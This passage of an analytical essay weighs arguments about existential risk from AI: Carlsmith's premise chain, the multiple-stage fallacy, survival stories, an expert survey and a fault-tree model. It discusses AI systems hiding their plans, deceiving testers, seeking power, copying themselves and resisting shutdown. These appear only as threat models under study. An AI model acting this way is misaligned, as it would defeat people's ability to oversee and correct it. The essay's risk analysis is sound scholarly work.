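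Including the companies doesn't necessarily make the scenario less likely. An AI that depends on chip factories and power stations will probably advance more slowly than one that needs nothing, but a company with competitors has a reason to skip tests. In his table of risks, El Louadi claims that four firms control 90% of computing power, which he considers a more serious danger than superintelligence. This concentration matters for Bostrom's scenario too, because a government would have only four firms to regulate, but any one of them could affect everyone by ignoring a warning.

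### Checkpoints

The scenario gives engineers and lawmakers little to work on, so they have a practical reason to dislike it. An inspector can't check for a decisive strategic advantage the way they would check an aircraft's wing for cracks. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that if governments treated AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, they could write laws against "specific, observable failure modes" without first settling what a superintelligence might do. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way of reducing some risk, while very few dealt with extinction.

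Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligence. She answers that aircraft inspections were also primitive at first and became strict through decades of learning from failures. That method depends on surviving the failures, and Yudkowsky thinks we can't count on that. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he expects that people could work out how to make superintelligence safe if they had unlimited time and attempts, as science normally assumes.

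Other critics think that there are plenty of places to intervene and that Bostrom's supporters overlook them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). One species has driven another to extinction by competing for its resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, and by changing its environment, and they argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI with its energy and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive, as we have reason to protect the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without us only once mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation and cable-laying all ran without human workers. They call each major step towards such an economy a natural checkpoint, where people could stop and reconsider. Giving an AI control of weapons would be another.

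Some critics accept that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. But they think guessing at a superintelligence's tactics gives nobody a concrete defence, while teaching people to recognise today's scams does.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate this line of thought as a formal argument: a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, people can intervene at each one, and so they can prevent the catastrophe. The paper also quotes a shorter version from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice to anyone afraid of a doomsday computer is "don't build one".

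Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists. They expect it to earn money on the financial markets, win people over with persuasive messages, hack into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. Stopping before anyone builds it seems more promising to them, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to hold back. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers still understand little of how their models work. When the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading AI companies joined.

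Both sides infer too much. The critics infer from an opportunity to intervene that people would be able to prevent the disaster. But somebody has to notice the checkpoint, have the authority to stop there and be willing to accept the losses. If commercial pressure gets a system past one checkpoint, it may well get it past the next, so five checkpoints could offer much less protection than they would if they were independent. Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on the definition of superintelligence. An AI that is better than people in nearly every field could presumably design a better chip factory, but it would still need somebody to build it. The refusal to pause in 2023 is also only one case, and companies might act differently after a serious accident.

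### Do people react?

In the paperclip story, nobody intervenes: no one at the factory questions the bill for steel, and there are no strikes, lawsuits from neighbours or visits from tax inspectors. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company Alphabet, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was wiping them out and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that by 2023 Schmidt himself saw AI as an existential risk, though he was mainly worried about malicious use. His earlier question is still a good one, and it applies even more to scenarios of slow decline, where people would have decades to react.

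In Bostrom's scenario, people fail to stop the AI for two reasons. The AI hides its plans while they could still stop it, and after a fast takeoff they have no time left. Both reasons depend on assumptions about the AI that critics dispute. If the takeoff were slower or the AI were worse at deception, a writer would have to explain why courts, voters and rival companies all failed to act.

Some critics argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, gullibility and greed. They add that we already have good reasons to guard against these failings, so we have little need to study takeovers by a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty.

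Their main objection is that this doesn't follow, because we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also question whether every disaster requires a failing. Several research groups could each work carefully and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but on such a broad definition practically every accident with any technology comes from human frailty, and we learn nothing about AI from the claim. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI.

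### Distraction

A more political complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Richards and colleagues and El Louadi make this complaint, and Swoboda and colleagues find it in a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, turns companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

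Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of this. Investment in generative AI did increase nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They admit that there can be some trade-off, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

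Much of their case comes from a few political episodes and a blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. His findings show that attention to present harms hasn't collapsed, but not how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. If such talk does distract from present harms, that is a reason to discuss the scenario less, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is false.

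### Losing to a stronger chess player

When asked how a superintelligence would defeat us, Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't know and doesn't think he needs to. He says in his TED talk that he can't predict how you would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but he can predict that you would lose. If he could predict Stockfish's moves, he could play chess that well himself. On this view, it is unreasonable to ask for the exact method, because only someone as clever as the superintelligence could supply it. Any specific story, such as an attack by marching robots, would probably be wrong.

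*Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point with the example of a friend driving someone to the airport in a strange city. The passenger may have no idea which way the car will turn at the next junction, but can still be confident of reaching the airport.

This kind of inference is good and common, but it depends on certain conditions. *Belief in Intelligence* names two. Yudkowsky can predict that the world champion Garry Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes that Kasparov is strong enough to do it. Chess also meets two unstated conditions, since the players start with equal forces and nothing outside the board affects the game.

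An AI's skill doesn't help us predict the outcome unless we also know what the AI is trying to do. In chess, the rules set the goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss what an AI would want in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), again using Stockfish as an example. The review in Lawfare quotes their explanation that Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes its chances. They argue that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us *what* the AI will want. They expect companies to have trouble controlling that, and their conclusion needs only a goal that conflicts with human survival. Whether training is likely to produce such a goal is disputed, and the argument about shutdown depended on the same question.

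Strength is easy to measure in chess. Players have Elo ratings, and a difference of *d* points gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)).

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applies this to the author's own rating of about 1,100. It gives a chance of about 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, who is rated 2,853. Against Stockfish 14, at about 3,549, the formula gives roughly 1 in 1.3 million, though titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large.

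Without ratings, people can badly misjudge a gap in skill. In the dialogue *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr Humman grants that his opponent may have played three times as many chess games, but he reasons that the extra games can't make much difference because the most important lessons come early. Their ratings would show that he is wrong, but nobody has a comparable scale for running an economy or seizing power. Bostrom's supporters can say that a superintelligence is far stronger by definition, but then the argument only covers systems that meet the definition, and somebody still has to show that one will exist.

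The chess analogy also leaves out the starting position. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, even AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen. If losing a pawn lowers a player's rating by about 200 points and losing a queen lowers it by ten times as much, AlphaZero would drop from about 3,500 to about 1,500, well below the grandmaster's 2,500. This estimate comes from arithmetic with ratings rather than actual games, and the factor of ten may not hold at that level. A new AI would start with no army, factories or electricity supply of its own, and nobody knows how large a handicap that would be.

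Chance also matters more outside chess. The LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* includes the argument that greater intelligence pays off on average over a long time but may not decide a single contest. For example, someone much cleverer than any meteorologist would still struggle to beat an ordinary person at a single forecast of the weather a year ahead. But a patient AI could wait for a contest in which chance mattered less, and it could fight more than once.

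The chess reply answers people who reject the scenario because nobody can say how a superintelligence would win. If a superintelligence existed, had aims that conflicted with our survival and could get the means to act on them, our not knowing its method should not reassure us. But the reply gives no reason to think these conditions will hold. It also gives little guidance on where to intervene, apart from not building a superintelligence, and on that point Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pinker.

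### "AI 2027" and the cost of detail

In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to supply the missing detail. The story follows a fictional American AI company month by month as it competes with a Chinese rival and uses its own AI to speed up its research. Governments and the public react, and there are two endings, depending on whether the company slows down. El Louadi still classes it as speculative extrapolation from the chain of Good and Bostrom, and complains that it pays minimal attention to economics. But the story includes companies, rival states and decisions that somebody could have made differently.

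It also contains dates, which make it much easier to check. A claim that AI will be doing most of a company's research by the end of 2027 can be proved false at that point, unlike the claim that AI will one day escape human control.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, because each detail is another thing that has to happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that people lose control of an advanced AI within some period. If they do, there is a 90% chance that AI has first taken over most AI research, and a 50% chance that a foreign government has stolen a leading model. If these two are independent, the chance of the whole story is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50, or 9%. If there is a one in ten chance that everything happens in the months the story gives, the total falls below 1%. It would then be no surprise if the story didn't come true exactly as written, and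 the risk of losing control would still be 20%.

How much a failed prediction should matter depends on how likely the predicted event would be if people *kept* control. Suppose the theft has a 30% chance in that case, and the takeover of research 20%. The table shows how the original 20% estimate should change once we know whether each event has happened.

| Detail | Chance if people lose control | Chance if they don't | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
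|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government steals a leading model | 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| AI takes over most AI research | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |

We learn fairly little about the broader claim from whether the theft happens. The takeover of research is a much better test, because it is likely if the claim is true and unlikely otherwise. A missed date often matters less than either, since an event that comes a year late can have the same consequences.

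However, an author who explains away every failed detail as unimportant is back to making a claim nobody can test. To avoid this, the author has to say before the predicted dates which details the argument depends on and how much a failure would lower the estimate.

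## Carlsmith's chain of six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the scenario in which AI takes control into six premises, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a chance of about 5% that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. This lets readers check each step and its probability.

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He thinks numbers communicate his views better than phrases like "significant risk", though he wants readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right.

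Carlsmith shares Bostrom's central worry that a capable agent with the wrong goal has reason to seek power, but his argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, an AI that improves itself, or a single system that gets ahead of all the others. Many systems of different kinds might seek power, and he counts their combined effect.

### The systems

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They are advanced in that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan by using a model of the world to choose actions that further an objective. They are strategically aware in that this model is good enough for them to work out what they could do with more power, or what would happen if they tried to stop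 people from switching them off.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but it isn't an APS system because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't one either, unless it writes the plan to further some objective. An APS system needn't be a superintelligence, since it could be brilliant at persuasion and mediocre at engineering. Some APS systems would be too weak to threaten anybody on their own.

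### The premises

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

Premise 1 is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gives this a 65% probability. He relies on expert surveys and his colleagues' forecasts, and spends little time on the question. Readers with other views about the pace of AI can substitute their own estimate.

Premise 2, which Carlsmith puts at 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan and understand the wider world. These abilities seem useful for many jobs, and they might also appear as a by-product of making AI more sophisticated. The other 20% mostly covers a future in which collections of narrow, specialised systems do these jobs instead.

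Premise 3 is that it would be much harder to build an APS system that won't seek power in unintended ways, in any situation it actually meets, than to build one that would but still looks attractive enough for somebody to use. Carlsmith gives this a 40% chance. The safe kind may be harder to build because developers choose AI systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, and power helps with most objectives, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. (Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges several attempts to prove this mathematically.) But training against visible power-seeking may help a lot, and ordinary tests should reveal many of the bad systems. A system could pass those tests by deceiving people, but only if its objectives favored being put to use and nobody caught the deception.

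Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to premise 4, that some of these systems, once in use, will seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If premise 3 is true, dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and look good to buyers, so he expects the least responsible companies to use them and others to follow for fear of falling behind. But he also expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and nobody wants to be responsible for damage on that scale.

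Premise 5, which Carlsmith puts at 40%, is that this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. The report discusses what an AI would need for this, including secrecy, money, computing power, factories and human helpers. Many of these are hard to get unnoticed, since a chip factory, for instance, costs billions of dollars. The people trying to stop the AI would have AI of their own, and a frightening accident could lead to recalls, new laws or an international ban. But these responses could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from accidents, or if safe systems cost so much more that careful companies can't compete. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after people start using them, and seek power only once other systems have caused enough disruption.

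Premise 6, to which Carlsmith assigns 95%, is that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. The main reason to doubt it is that a very intelligent AI might work out what is right and act on it, an idea also raised in the debate over Bostrom's scenario. Carlsmith doesn't find this likely.

### Multiplying the premises

The first two premises together have a probability of 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. Multiplying by 0.40 for the difficulty of alignment gives 20.8%, then by 0.65 for the trillion dollars of damage gives 13.5%, then by 0.40 for the loss of power gives 5.4%, and then by 0.95 for premise 6 gives about 5.1%. The table repeats the calculation with the probability of each of the first five premises raised by 15 percentage points.

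| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Raised figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 95% | 76% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 55% | 41.8% |
| 4. They cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 80% | 33.4% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 55% | 18.4% |
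| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 17.5% |

Raising five of the six premises by 15 percentage points each increases the total from about 5% to about 17%, while lowering them by the same amount reduces it to about 1%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each premise could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of 18. Such a gap is plausible because someone who is generally pessimistic about companies and governments will tend to give higher probabilities throughout the chain.

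Raising a low probability changes the total more than raising a high one by the same number of percentage points. Going from 40% to 55% multiplies the total by almost 1.4, while going from 80% to 95% multiplies it by less than 1.2. New evidence about alignment, or about people's ability to recover control, would therefore change the total more than equally strong evidence about incentives.

Carlsmith did a similar exercise with low and high estimates for his premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He writes that his best guess moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 5% estimate is therefore too unstable to distinguish a 3% risk from an 8% one. It does conflict with the view that the risk is one in a million, and anyone who holds that view should be able to name the premises they consider nearly impossible.

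In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone can't explain this increase, because the other four figures would give only 9.9% even if premises 1 and 2 were certain. He must also have become more worried about one of the later premises, or about routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics often say that this method makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to less than 2% overall. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination,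 whereas Silver's figures for the last two stages would have given 25%.

Trump won, but events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so his victory alone doesn't show Silver was wrong. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chances in the later stages should be higher.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has an 80% chance of happening in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, we are probably in a careless world, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. After two steps, the chance of the third is 76%. The correct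 total is 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76, or about 26%, more than twice the 12.5% estimate.

The multiplication rule is sound, but people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and to adjust their later estimates enough. Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 to 5 are 40%, 65% and 40%. Unlike the figures in the example, they don't rise steadily. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because premise 5 involves a far bigger disaster than premise 4, so a low figure might be right even after a proper adjustment.

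Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, applied the criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He points out that a person who wants to seem reasonable will avoid extreme figures and stay near 50% for each step. With *n* steps, this pushes the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He suspects that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects this habit.

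The number of steps is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, covers much the same argument but includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. If every extra step lowered the overall probability, an author could produce almost any answer by adding more steps.

Carlsmith had anticipated this and included a version with only three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The total is again about 5%, but under Soares's rule it should have been closer to 12.5%. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith already knew the longer version's answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares ran a better one on himself. He had put the chance of catastrophe at 77% with three premises, and his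 total fell to 69% with six, even though he was expecting the effect.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman defends staged estimates. Yudkowsky had criticised Silver's forecast and one of Kaufman's on whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, arguing in part that sceptics are tempted to list more stages. Kaufman replies that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He also thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to overlook how much can go wrong.

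In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith mainly answers that some claims do require many separate things to happen. His example is the prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you have won the lottery. It would be silly to call this moderately likely just to avoid multiplying small numbers. A short argument can leave such requirements unstated, so its estimate may be too high. Carlsmith thinks at least three parts of the AI argument are separate: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail to deal with it.

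He accepts that a common cause, such as fast takeoff or general incompetence, could connect the later steps. But he sees little reason why the difficulty of alignment, a technical fact, should depend on how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. This seems right, but an early arrival would leave less time to solve the problem, and Soares himself would give much better odds if AI came after 2070.

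### Routes outside the chain

A catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false. Carlsmith mentions that somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or that a system outside his definition might seek power anyway. He therefore calls his 5% a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Soares thinks these alternative routes matter more and wants estimates to take more account of them.

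Carlsmith replies that his premises cover nearly all the usual stories in which AI seeks power. Any such story must include a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control, and most also involve strong incentives and difficult alignment. This is a good answer for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, which are all he set out to estimate. He deliberately excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned AI ruins the future without seeking power. His 5% therefore isn't an estimate of the total existential risk from AI, though people could easily mistake it for one.

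The 2070 cutoff also leaves out later risk. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises the concern that Carlsmith frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when we need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If people in 2070 were barely keeping thousands of dangerous systems under control, the calculation would count this as a success, even though the danger would continue in 2071.

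*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which an author lists many ways for something to happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each. Suppose that ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 3%, so the chance that at least one occurs is 26%. An author who rates each at 7% gets 52%, twice the true figure, even though a four-point overestimate is hard to notice in any single route.

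### Survival stories

Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for today's world to end in catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask what could save us. They think stories of destruction always sound speculative, which gives sceptics an easy reply. If sceptics had to explain how humanity survives, their stories might be just as speculative.

They consider four such stories. In a technical plateau, nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI because the science is too difficult. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but has no goal that would lead it to destroy us. In the oversight story, some AI has such a goal, but people reliably detect this and switch the AI off.

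Cappelen and colleagues raise problems for each. A technical plateau would have to last despite the money and talent now going into AI. Ruling out superintelligence may also not be enough, since millions of AIs with merely human abilities could be dangerous if they ran the economy and the weapons. A ban would need the agreement of competitors who each gain by continuing. Accidents might persuade them to agree, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal.

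Indifference to people may not be enough for alignment, because an indifferent AI might still compete with them for energy and materials. And if it left for space instead, its makers would build another one that they could use.

The authors consider a period of a few thousand years, and oversight has to work throughout it. Suppose oversight has only a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one failure in 2,000 years is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The 0.1% is invented, and the risk might fall as people gain experience. The authors reply that AI will also keep gaining new abilities, so safety techniques will sometimes lag behind.

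They then estimate the risk by multiplying together the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing four coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads. The table shows their calculations for five imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
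| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper contains two slips here. It says that the strong optimist considers *survival* 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 34% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three. The paper also says that someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance should put the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

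Neither slip affects their main conclusion, that the risk is probably at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus prevents catastrophe, keeping the total risk below 5% requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works in the remaining cases. They find such confidence hard to justify given the problems they have raised. But these problems are mostly reasons why each story *could* fail, which are far from enough to estimate the probability that it will.

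The stories also affect one another, since better oversight can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They recommend making more political use of accidents that occur, but they don't conclude that we should let accidents happen.

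Despite its title, *AI Survival Stories* has the same mathematical form as Carlsmith's chain. In both, a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and any one success prevents it. Soares's criticism therefore applies to both. Truly reversing the argument would mean listing several things that must all go right for humanity to survive. In Soares's example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. With cautious-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%, so the risk is 77.5%.

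Carlsmith objects that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. If they are certain to survive when all three hold, and have even odds otherwise, the chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%, compared with 22.5% if they survive only when all three hold.

Someone with no idea about any of these questions might answer 50% to all of them. The risk would then be 1.6% with Carlsmith's six premises, 6.25% with the four survival stories and 87.5% with Soares's three requirements. This person knows equally little in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the author framed the problem. Evidence about the individual steps can reduce this effect by giving people a reason to move away from 50%.

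The totals from the different papers also cover different periods and outcomes. Carlsmith's figure covers the period to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead. They exclude a future in which AI rules the world but leaves people free to run their own lives. Carlsmith would count that future as permanent disempowerment if humans hadn't chosen it, and gives a 95% chance that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

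### Where the estimates diverge

Carlsmith and Soares both gave figures for all six premises, so we can see which premises account for their disagreement. The last column is Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
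| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. They cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| Total | 5% | 69% | 13 |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about how hard alignment is and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a total loss of power. If Soares accepted Carlsmith's figures for just these two premises, his overall estimate would fall from 69% to about 13%.

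Soares thinks few systems could cause a trillion-dollar disaster without also being able to kill everyone. He expects AI's abilities to jump as the quality of its thinking improves, just as 100,000 hours of work by trained engineers can achieve things that a million hours by six-year-olds can't. AI might therefore pass through the dangerous but survivable range in a weekend. Carlsmith finds this example fairly convincing, though he points out that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve. He told Soares he was considering a higher figure for premise 5.

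They also disagree about how people would react to a warning. Soares points to Covid-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith answers with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did much less damage but still had a large effect on policy. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he expects companies and researchers would be much less willing to keep building bigger systems of the same kind. He can also imagine research bans, and even countries threatening to bomb each other's largest data centres. Soares agrees that this might be enough, but thinks such a limited disaster is unlikely.

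These are only two people, and both worked on AI risk professionally. Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are already worried about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a wider group of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He asked them to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several of the statements roughly match a step in Carlsmith's chain.

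| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce it | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
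| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The three groups differ least about whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and most about whether people could turn it off anyway. But the statement about turning AI off includes the word "always", so even someone who thinks it would nearly always work could easily reject it. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree strongly about people's ability to regain control.

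People's answers tend to be correlated. Field identifies one cluster of people who see AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an agent that may escape control. People in the first cluster tend to believe that AI will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk. This is a problem for anyone who multiplies the premises' probabilities, because a person's doubts about one premise are rarely independent of their doubts about the next. Much of the variation in people's final estimates may come from their general view of what AI is.

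Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety theory. Overall, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. He suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. They might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so we can't tell from the survey whether knowledge causes concern.

The sample is also small and may not be typical. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field was affiliated with. Opinion was less polarised than the two clusters might suggest. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have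 agreed with both.

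## Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Carlsmith estimates the probability that all of his premises are true, so other routes to catastrophe enter his estimate only as a percentage point or two that he would add at the end. A fault tree can include both steps that must all happen and alternatives of which any one is enough. Engineers have long used fault trees to study nuclear power plants and spacecraft. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), published five years before Carlsmith's report, presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

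### Gates and cut sets

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards, asking at each step what would immediately cause the event in question. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if they must all occur together, or with an OR gate if any one of them is enough. The tree ends in basic events, such as a valve that sticks, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

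NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) includes the example of a small rocket thruster that keeps firing after it should have stopped. Propellant reaches the thruster through two valves in a row, so both have to stay open (an AND gate). A valve can stay open because it sticks or because it still has power (an OR gate). The power stays on if the timer that normally cuts it and the operator's backup emergency switch both fail.

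The analyst works out the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event but wouldn't if any one of them were missing. The thruster has seven, each containing two events, so no single fault can keep it firing. With the handbook's hypothetical failure rates, the chance of the top event is about 0.023%. The cut set in which the timer doesn't run out (2%) and the operator doesn't use the switch (1%) accounts for 86% of this, so better valves would hardly make the thruster safer.

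Cut sets also prevent the mistake of treating linked failures as independent. Multiplying the two valves' separate chances of staying open would give about 0.0003%, which is more than 80 times too low because the same timer and switch control both valves.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a first failure to what could happen next. If rocket fuel leaks, for example, the tree branches on whether the leak is large enough to explode and whether the fuel reaches something that ignites it. Many branches end harmlessly. Carlsmith's chain resembles a single path through an event tree, where every step turns out badly.

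### The six conditions

Barrett and Baum, who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, call their tree the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH). Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined, assuming only that the loss of human control isn't one in itself. Their top event therefore differs from an existential catastrophe. It could include a disaster from which humanity recovers, and it excludes a permanent but peaceful loss of human influence, which Carlsmith would very probably count as existential.

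An AND gate joins six conditions beneath the top event, so the event occurs only if all six hold. The first three give an AI the power to cause a catastrophe, and the other three lead it to use that power. "Seed AI" means the first AI that can repeatedly improve itself.

| Condition | What could prevent it | Interventions in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | Physical limits, or limits of human ability | None |
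| Somebody creates a seed AI | Nobody tries, or every project fails or stops | Review boards for risky research |
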